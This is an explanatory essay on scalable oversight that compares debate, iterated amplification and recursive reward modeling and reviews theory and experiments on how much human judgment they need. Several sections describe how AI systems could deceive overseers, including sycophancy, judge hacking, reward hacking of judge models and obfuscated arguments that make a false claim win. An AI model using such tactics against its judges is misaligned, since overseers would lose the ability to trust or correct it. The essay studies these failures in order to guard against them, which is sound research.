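# How much human judgment debate and iterated amplification still require

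## Where people decide in debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a weaker supervisor, usually a person, correctly assess the work of a stronger AI system. The person usually could not have produced this work and cannot check it just by reading it. Three of the best-known methods date from 2018. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides who wins. They also proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI that take sub-questions, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats. Researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI assistants by evaluating their work, then use those assistants to help evaluate the next system.

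Each method replaces a judgment too hard for anyone to make with several smaller ones that people may be able to make. People still have to judge, and how much to trust the result depends on which judgments are left to them.

### Why approval stops working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train a language model. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. This works as long as judging a result is easier than producing it, which is often the case. Few people could program a simulated robot to do a backflip, but nearly anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

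*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. It notes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. The paper suggests asking for an explanation too, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

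Explanations can get very long, though. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would take so long to verify one contract that a single training label would be too expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that skimming won't do either, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with code. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

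A rater who cannot tell good work from bad still has to choose, and the model learns from that choice. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that human judgments in this kind of training can favor sycophantic answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so the errors that survive training are not a random sample.

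Shah and colleagues' standard is that the feedback replacing the click should be as good as the person could give after understanding all the reasons the system had for its output, and with unlimited ability to reflect. No actual rater meets that standard. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are attempts to approach it with real raters.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question and each give an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning. The paper suggests giving the judge a plain-language instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

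"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali. The first debater objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends once one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches or about Hawaii, because a debate follows a single path down the enormous tree of points and counterpoints that bear on the question. If both sides play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because the loser could have steered toward a better one. Beth Barnes, who has worked on debate, described it similarly on the podcast AXRP (2021). In her description, one debater has a tree of argument in mind, and the other walks through it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If a capable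 searcher ends up at a sound leaf, that is evidence about the leaves it passed over.

In longer disputes, the debaters break the question down as they go. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a software example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it and claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second contests only one step, a call to an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can now look up the version number and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the program. The claim about the version number is a leaf claim, one that comes at the end of a chain of decompositions and that somebody judges directly.

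Besides deciding the leaf claim, the judge has to accept that it settles the larger question, which requires an aggregation rule. Irving and colleagues want a strict rule, under which a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. They worry that people will find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, and the opponent shows that the weak point was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one and award the debate to the wrong side.

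Arguments that draw on several lines of evidence are harder still. One debater can summarize the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the lines of evidence combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

In amplification, a person and an AI system answer questions together, with no opposing sides. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person $H$, the system $X$, and the two working together $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Given a question $Q$, the person asks $X$ a helpful sub-question, reads its answer, and then asks another. After a fixed number of rounds, the person writes an answer $A$ to $Q$. $X$ then trains on the pair $(Q, A)$ so that next time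 it can produce $A$ without the intermediate steps.

At the start $X$ answers at random and the person is effectively alone. $X$ picks up the simple answers first. The person can then lean on those to answer slightly harder questions, $X$ learns these in turn, and so on. What drives the process is that a person with several copies of $X$ should do a little better than $X$ by itself. (In the 2018 experiments a hard-coded program took the person's place, so they leave open whether people can play the part.)

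In amplification, the person decides which sub-questions to ask, how to combine the replies, and what to answer when no help is needed. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the person combines the sub-answers. Combining them usually involves values as well as facts. In their example of two designs for a public transit system, the sub-questions cover usefulness, cost and risk. To recommend a design, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare the benefits. The designer makes an earlier, less visible decision in choosing the range of training questions, which must be broad enough to cover every sub-question that might come up.

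If the training worked perfectly, $X$ would answer any question exactly as the person would if they could consult $X$. The $X$ they consult would answer in the same way, so the result is equivalent to a person who consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Paul Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as a massive tree of humans and notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

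HCH is useful because it separates the question of whether a trained model matches the tree from the question of whether the tree's answers are any good. Hubinger writes that the quality of the answers is likely to depend heavily on which people fill the tree and what policy they follow. At every node of HCH, a person breaks a question down and puts the answers together, so the ideal contains vastly more human judgment than ordinary rating does. But amplification reduces the number of times anyone has to ask an actual person.

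Irving and colleagues compare the two schemes by dividing amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that finds sub-questions, and a Checker that combines the replies. In debate, the judge corresponds to the Checker and the opposing debater to the Questioner. The Questioner learns by imitating people's sub-questions, but the debater learns from winning, so debate can work even when no person would think of the right sub-question. However, the judge no longer controls which sub-questions come up.

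### Recursive reward modeling

In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task whose results the user can evaluate unaided. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate $A_2$'s work, and in general $A_{k-1}$ helps train $A_k$. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would take far too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can judge whether a helper has done one well.

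At every level of recursive reward modeling, the user rates the helpers, splits the evaluation into aspects and combines the reports into an overall assessment. The split has to be exhaustive. If the user forgets an aspect, the next agent may push it in any direction, since that aspect doesn't affect its reward. In a debate, an opponent is rewarded for pointing out such a gap, but recursive reward modeling has no such critic unless the designers add one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for what it leaves out.

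"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" says the user's share of the work will probably shrink and become more abstract as $k$ grows, because the user can leave details to automated systems once they are trusted. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger ones in $A_k$. The answer greatly affects how accurate the user's early ratings need to be.

Side by side, the points at which a person decides look like this:

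| Decision | Debate | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Someone writes the judge's instruction | A designer picks the range of training questions | The user picks which helper tasks to train first |
| Decomposition | The debaters propose it; the judge accepts that it bears on the question | The person chooses each sub-question | The user splits the evaluation and must leave nothing out |
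| Leaf claims | The judge decides the last point in dispute | The person answers questions that need no help | The user rates the simplest helpers unaided |
| Aggregation rule | The judge applies it, for instance "one refuted point loses" | The person combines the sub-answers | The user combines the helpers' reports |
| Verdict | The judge names a winner | No separate verdict: the combined answer is what the AI learns | The user evaluates the result |
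| Labels for a stand-in model | Human verdicts train a judge model | Human sub-questions and answers train an imitator | Human evaluations train the reward model |

### A 300-page budget report

The differences are easier to see when all three schemes are applied to the same problem. Suppose a city publishes a 300-page budget report, and the question is whether its main conclusion is sound. The report concludes that the city can pay its pensions for ten years without raising taxes and have $90 million left over. The projection on page 212 includes a state grant of $40 million a year for all ten years, but the grant agreement on page 287 ends after year six. The four missing years come to $160 million, which turns the $90 million surplus into a $70 million shortfall.

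In a debate, one system defends the report and the other attacks it. Suppose the critic says the income forecast is too high. The defender divides income into taxes, fees and grants, and stands by each figure. The critic disputes the grants figure, then narrows the dispute to one grant and quotes page 287. The judge then only has to check a subtraction and whether the agreement on that page ends after year six, which takes a minute. But the defender may reply that the state has renewed this grant every time it came up. Now the judge has to decide whether a city can prudently budget on a renewal that nobody has signed, a question the report doesn't answer. Which of these two questions the judge faces depends on what the debaters find it useful to argue.

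In amplification, the person answering the top-level question never reads the report. They ask $X$ which assumptions the conclusion rests on, whether the income forecast is realistic and whether the costs are complete. At other points in training, each of those is the main question and a person asks narrower ones, until someone asks when the grant ends and reads page 287. So a person sees the date here too, and a person also decides a question at every level above it. At the top, that question might be "The forecast includes money nobody has promised, and the costs look complete; is the conclusion sound?" If no one along the way thinks to ask how long the grants last, the flaw can go undetected.

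To train an agent to review budget reports through recursive reward modeling, the developers first train helpers to trace a figure to its source, check sums and list assumptions. The user can grade the tracing helper by opening page 287. Later, the agent reviews the whole report, and the user judges that review with the help of the helpers' findings. If the user assigned no helper to check how long each source of income lasts, a review that misses the grant may well score as high as one that catches it.

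### The human oracle

To prove anything about these schemes, theorists need a stand-in for the person, and they use a box. In complexity theory an oracle is a black box that a program can query and that replies in a single step, with no account of how it works. In their 2023 paper Brown-Cohen and colleagues let an oracle represent human judgment, and a program that queries it represents a set of written instructions. A post on the subject, UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, gives the human oracle a simple type:

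$$H : Q \to \Delta A$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $A$ the set of answers, and $\Delta A$ the set of probability distributions over answers. The box returns a distribution because people don't always give the same answer to a question. It might return "yes" 99 times in 100 when asked whether the grant agreement ends after year six, but perhaps 60 times in 100 when asked whether it is prudent to count on a renewal. Asking more people corrects for occasional slips but not for systematic errors, which are mistakes that judges make every time a certain kind of question comes up. If the wording of the agreement misleads every reader, the box gives the same wrong answer however many times the program queries it.

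Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate treat the human judgments as defining what is correct, so the oracle cannot be wrong. In their own model, the person is a checker who may carry out a check badly, and the model requires a separate bound on how often this happens. Their model seems more natural for the date on page 287, since there is a fact to get wrong. It is less obvious that anything beyond careful human judgment settles whether counting on a renewal is prudent.

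In the 2023 paper, both the debaters and the verifier, the procedure that decides the winner, may query the oracle. A human rater has to answer only the verifier's queries. When a debater queries the oracle in training, it predicts what people would say from what it already knows about them.

Models can make some of these decisions in a person's place. Irving and colleagues expect that having people judge every debate will be too expensive, so they propose training models to predict the human verdict and judge most debates. They assume judging is easier than debating, so the judge model can be less capable than the debaters, and people can test it by judging the same debates. Christiano and colleagues similarly train an imitator, $H'$, to ask subquestions and combine the answers as the person does. $H'$ then generates the training data for $X$. Hubinger mentions using the model in the person's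 place for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. In recursive reward modeling, the agent always gets its reward from a model trained on the user's feedback.

In theory, replacing the human judge with a model trained on human labels changes nothing, because the judge is treated as a box that returns answers either way. In training, debaters now have to fool a model instead of a person, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats hacking the judge as the default outcome unless designers restrict the players. The replacement also moves human decisions earlier, so once training is over, human judgment may be present only through the labels people already gave. At that point, Irving and colleagues would simply take the system's opening answer, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate and trust the answer if the opponent finds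 no flaw. Shah and colleagues say it is an open question what form human involvement should take.

All of these methods "bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) puts it. Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one. A capable system may also learn to win by exploiting the judge's prior beliefs and intuitions, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking.

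The question concerns problems whose answers no person can check, and AI systems far more capable than the person who rewards them. Is there a scheme that needs only a few human judgments, however long the underlying work is, and in which people make each judgment correctly even when the systems influence which questions they get?

These demands conflict. In the budget debate, the judge settles a dispute about 300 pages by reading only page 287, which takes little effort but means that one misreading can make the result wrong. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but, as Zhang and colleagues note, every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Even if people usually get a kind of question right, a debater may pick the version they get wrong.

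## How few judgments a dispute can be reduced to

"Little human judgment" can mean four things: the judge has few decisions to make, each decision is easy, the method still gives the right result when the judge gets some decisions wrong, or the judge needs no special expertise. Whether a city can prudently count on an unsigned grant renewal is a single decision, but a hard one. A city treasurer would probably make it better than most people, and a mistake would make the wrong side win the debate. Checking every sum in the 300-page report would take thousands of decisions, nearly all of which a schoolchild could get right.

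Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication solving a problem takes, establishes only how many decisions a judge has to make. That number is tiny, even for computations far too long for anyone to follow.

### A fast judge and two unlimited debaters

For their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, that reads a statement and returns true or false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a fast algorithm. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power.

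On its own, $H$ can answer only the questions that a fast algorithm can answer, a class known as P. If Alice may hand $H$ a solution $x$ to check, $H$ can also settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are fast to check. Letting Bob reply extends the range further. Alice now wins only if she can find a statement $x$ such that $H$ still sides with her after every reply $y$ that Bob could make, which logicians write as $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further turn adds another quantifier:

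$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players decides every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. A textbook theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a formula that alternates "there exists" and "for all", and a debate judged by $H$ is that formula played as a game.

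Nobody could read through every continuation of a first move in the board game Go, but as in the vacation debate, a single path is enough. If perfect players continue from that move, the result of their game shows whether the move wins. A beginner can referee that game by checking that both players follow the rules and counting the score.

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. Bob asks for her count up to 512. She gives the correct figure, 97, which commits her to 76 primes in the upper half, where there are only 75. Bob picks the upper half and asks her to split it again. However she splits a false count, the count for at least one half must also be false. After ten splits only one number is left, say 1,007, and Alice has to maintain that it is prime. The judge divides it by 19, gets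 53, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has checked ten sums and one number. A hundred splits are enough to check a count of the primes up to $2^{100}$, which is about $10^{30}$.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind debate, that unlimited provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier, to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. Complexity theorists later found that such a verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning just one unlimited prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that these one-prover results fail when the computation consults a black box such as the human oracle. Adding Bob as a second, competing prover makes efficient checking possible again.

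Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in principle, the limit can be the strength of the models instead of the quality of the supervision. The judge's job can still be large, because $H$ may read the whole debate and a polynomial number of steps can be large. If the question is a million bits long and $H$ takes $n^3$ steps, $H$ takes $10^{18}$ steps.

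### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. It represents a question as a function $f$ that takes $n$ bits of input and returns one bit. One debater argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1, and together they produce a transcript. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each based on what it has already read, and gives a verdict. The debate query complexity of $f$, or $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the debater with the right answer to be able to force a correct verdict, whatever the opponent does. The transcript can be any length, because the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

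Cross-examination keeps this number low. The computation of $f$ can be represented as a circuit of $s$ gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. Suppose Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose output, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs.
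3. The verifier reads the address of that gate, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits.
4. The verifier reads three more bits: the output Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs.
5. If the output breaks the gate's rule, Bob wins. He also wins if he names the final gate and Alice herself wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the right answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to name. If it is 1, she can't get to 0 without at least one false step, because a computation whose steps are all correct ends in 1. She can put the false step wherever she likes, but she can't avoid having one. So

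$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(s) + 3.$$

For a computation of $2^{40}$ gates, about 1.1 trillion, the verifier reads at most 43 bits, 40 to find the disputed gate and 3 to check it. A person checking one gate per second would need about 35,000 years to check every gate. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit. A computer could use the 40 bits to look up the gate, so a person would have to make only one judgment, on the other three bits.

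The drawback is that Alice has to write out a trillion values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a version closer to the vacation debate, in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow down. The verifier reads about one bit per layer of the circuit. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers can require up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

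#### Why the number can't go much lower

A verifier that reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on those before it, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different positions over all possible debates. If $f$ depends on every one of its $n$ input bits, all of them must be among these positions. Otherwise, flipping a bit the verifier never reads could change the right answer without changing the verdict. So the verifier must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting it choose at random what to read lowers this bound only to $\log_2 n - 3$, even if it may be wrong a third of the time.

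Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for an input of that size, and the number they guarantee to be enough depends on the size of the circuit. A computation of $2^{40}$ gates on that input needs between 20 and 43 queries.

They also prove that the functions a verifier can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most a constant times $\log n$, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with an extra "advice" string of polynomial length that depends on the input's length but not its contents. One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. In a PSPACE debate, $H$ is itself a polynomial-size computation, so Alice can write out all of its steps and Bob can dispute one. For the judge with $10^{18}$ steps, this takes 63 bits if each step is one gate. The other half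 uses the limit on how much the verifier reads. A verifier that reads so few bits can only ever look at polynomially many positions, so the debaters can skip every round it would never look at, and its whole behavior fits into a table of polynomial size. In this model, whatever two unlimited debaters can convince a fast judge of, they can also convince a judge of who reads only $O(\log n)$ bits.

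### What the bound takes for granted

In this model both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false gate. This assumption is mild for a trillion gates, which a computer can recompute, but very strong for PSPACE as a whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the verifier can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power. Such debaters can run into obfuscated arguments, which are false but have a flaw neither side can feasibly find.

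The circuit is a bigger problem for questions in ordinary language. Alice, Bob and the verifier all know the circuit's wiring before the debate starts. Three bits are enough because the verifier already knows that the disputed gate is an OR and which two wires lead into it. Parts of the budget report, such as the total on page 212, have this kind of structure. But nobody has written down which findings, combined in which way, make the conclusion "sound".

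In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims as the debate goes on, and the parties agree beforehand only on a simple rule for combining the answers, not on a circuit. The rule might be that a claim is true if all of its sub-claims are, or if most published papers in the field support it. But people must also be able to verify easily that a proposed breakdown is valid. Unlike with a circuit, somebody has to decide during the debate whether the sub-claims really settle the claim above them, possibly at every level between the question and the leaf claim.

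Unlike a gate's output, a word can also change meaning during a debate. Suppose Alice says there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the lower range, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the upper one, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is right on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice, and there are only four primes. In *Writeup*, an account of their research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a form of cross-examination that helps prevent this. Each debater may put a question to an earlier copy of the opponent and quote the answer. Alice then has to say what "between" means before she knows which half Bob will attack, much as she has to fix every gate value before he names a gate. Cross-examination only helps if Bob notices which word is ambiguous.

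A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to a few lines of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both accept that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are each unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of any of these can still see that its uniqueness follows from what she has accepted, and rule against her. She can't retreat to an earlier line, because she said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a line that looks logical but hides a flaw. The example requires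 very little expertise and only one judgment, but the theorem doesn't show that people make that judgment well.

Questions about an uncertain future cause another problem. The halving trick from the prime-counting debate can also check a long simulation, but only if each step has exactly one correct result. Irving and colleagues note that when the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the result of each step so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. In a ten-year budget forecast, for example, she could assume ten good years, each with a one-in-ten chance. No single year would look absurd, but if the years are independent, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. Bob can't win by pointing to any one of them, so he would have to argue about the forecast as a whole, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

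Finally, the verifier never misjudges a gate, but people do. If they misjudged one gate in a billion, a circuit of $2^{40}$ gates would contain about 1,100 that they would get wrong, and Bob chooses which gate they see.

### Debates over pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 with a simple game that needed no language. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

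In the debate, both players saw the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels, and could choose which to show but couldn't lie about them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. Both players were run by a search program, rather than trained models, which tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed and on 85.2% with four.

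The honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, a 5 could easily pass for an 8, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show that a spot was dark where an 8 would have been bright.

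The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether Bob was needed or whether a single adviser who picked helpful pixels would do just as well. A 2026 rerun added that comparison, known as consultancy. It divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The single adviser named the class it could make the judge most confident in, true or not, and chose all four cells. In the debates, one player named a class and an opponent chose two of the four cells to undermine it. A program computed perfect play against the judge. The rerun used digits, clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), plus a "whitened" version of each, processed so that simple statistics gave no clue to the class.

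The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the judge stayed fixed. In the last two columns, an answer is correct if the adviser or first debater named the true class.

| Images | Judge, four random cells | Judge, averaged over every choice of cells | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
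| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Debate beat consultancy on every set, by as much as 23 points. But it beat the average of the judge's guesses over all possible choices of cells on only three of the six sets, by less than two points each time, and did worse on the other three. Taking that average requires no skilled players. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the adviser away from the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge.

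In the rerun, judges were then trained on the games themselves, so that they learned how players choose cells. When these judges could also see which class the adviser had named, debate lost its advantage. On MNIST, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%. There was plenty of room to do better in principle, because on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs the best possible four cells would have raised the fixed judge's accuracy to 70%. So the rerun gives little support to the theory's explanation of why debate should work. It is also a limited test of that explanation, because players who can only reveal cells can't make the intermediate claims that cross-examination depends on.

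### When the judge sees only part of the evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. The world is a long list of facts, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing facts, $N$ each. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal, but can consider only $2N$ facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

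If each debater can reveal $N$ facts and the answer depends on at most $N$, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on $N+1$ facts, the truth can lose, and in the worst case the error is as large as possible. Suppose each debater can reveal ten facts, and a claim is true only if eleven unlikely conditions all hold, which they do. The honest debater proves ten of them and the liar talks about something else. The judge still thinks the eleventh is unlikely, and so rejects a true claim.

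Misleading evidence can also use up the judge's patience. A liar brings up a real but unlikely problem, and the honest debater has to use a turn to present an equally unlikely fact that solves it, like the expedited passport service in the vacation debate. If the solution takes five facts to establish, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one objection.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order in which the debaters speak, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If perfect play takes the judge's estimate to 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, every answer in between is an equally good choice for the debaters, so the debate can produce an error of at least 0.2. The 2018 pixel results fit this pattern. With six pixels and digits named in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of games when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. When digits weren't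 named in advance, the order made a larger difference (67.4% and 81.5%) and lies succeeded more often.

Some questions are much easier for an impatient judge. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like answers from unrelated survey respondents, their effects add up. Each side presents its strongest evidence first, and the final error depends only on the difference between the evidence each side has left. The judge can stop early, once the losing side's remaining evidence is too weak to change the result. Debates also end close to the truth when some facts matter far more than others. In one version, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. With a hundred arguments per side, the error is then at most about a thousandth of the range of possible answers.

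The hardest case in the model is a question such as whether an odd or even number of 1,000 yes-or-no facts are true. If each fact is as likely to be true as false, a judge who has seen 999 of them knows no more about the answer than one who has seen none, so one debater has to be able to reveal all 1,000. With cross-examination, the judge can settle the same question by reading 13 bits. Alice writes down whether the count is odd or even after each fact, and Bob names a place where her tally goes wrong. The judge reads 10 bits to find the place, then one bit each for the tally before it, the fact itself and the tally after. The evidence is the same in both games, but with cross-examination Alice also makes 999 claims about it, any of which Bob can challenge. Kovařík and Carey don't let their debaters make such claims, but they regard adding them as critical to whether debate succeeds.

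## When breaking a claim down does not expose its flaw

Bob won the debates above because he could always name where Alice's argument went wrong. A debater with limited computing power may be sure that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. An argument is obfuscated if it has many plausible steps and neither debater knows where the flaw is.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice says the number is prime. She picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of her statements is false. But if he could reliably tell which one each time she split the range again, he could find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

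Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest side can explain why testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

In 2019 and 2020 their team had people argue about physics problems in front of judges who were attentive but knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and miss at least one on an easy physics quiz. Dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the team made both sides state explicit claims. After some debaters strung true claims together to suggest something false, the team let opponents debate whether the claims supported the answer. None of these changes stopped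 obfuscated arguments.

Such an argument is simple to make. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would support the answer, and is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong. They then support that sub-claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected so many false assumptions that they can prove almost anything.

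Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a claim $A$ that neither debater can settle and argues for both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". The first statement is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true, so exactly one of them is false and nobody knows which. She then defends each statement with two more in a similar way, choosing them so that a true statement always splits into two true ones. After ten rounds she has 1,024 leaf claims, exactly one of which is false.

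Even if the judge never misjudges a leaf claim, Bob can only guess which branch to follow. The debate therefore ends at a true leaf 1,023 times out of 1,024, and Alice wins because the judge correctly says that the leaf is true. If her conclusion had been true and her argument sound, she would have won all 1,024 times. A better judge can't widen this gap, because this one already makes no mistakes. To tell the flawed argument from the sound one, someone would have to check around a thousand leaves, and the debaters might as well write out the whole argument.

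A rule about unfound flaws doesn't help the judge either. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to name a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if Bob only has to insist that there is one somewhere, he can defeat any long honest argument. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long, and some of the trees Barnes and Christiano published for them already had about 30 claims with less than half the tree expanded. The debaters assigned similar probabilities to the leaf claims, differing at most by roughly 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim to favor the honest side.

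Bob may struggle to persuade the judge that Alice's whole approach is suspicious, because an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved hundreds of similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Amplification has a similar weakness, since a breakdown may include questions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a breakdown from a sound one without working through all of it.

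Some of this evidence is weak, because the published dishonest trees cover only three physics problems and nobody tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. But the logical version works whenever Alice has enough claims that neither side can settle. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would find any flaw. Random checks would do so if the argument is small, or if it can't be wrong unless many of its steps are. Researchers have since tried both approaches.

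### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is for arguments small enough to write out. Alice lists every step of her reasoning in a form that people could check. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that one. Unlike in the earlier form of cross-examination, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice can't obfuscate, because Bob can compare each of her steps with his own prediction.

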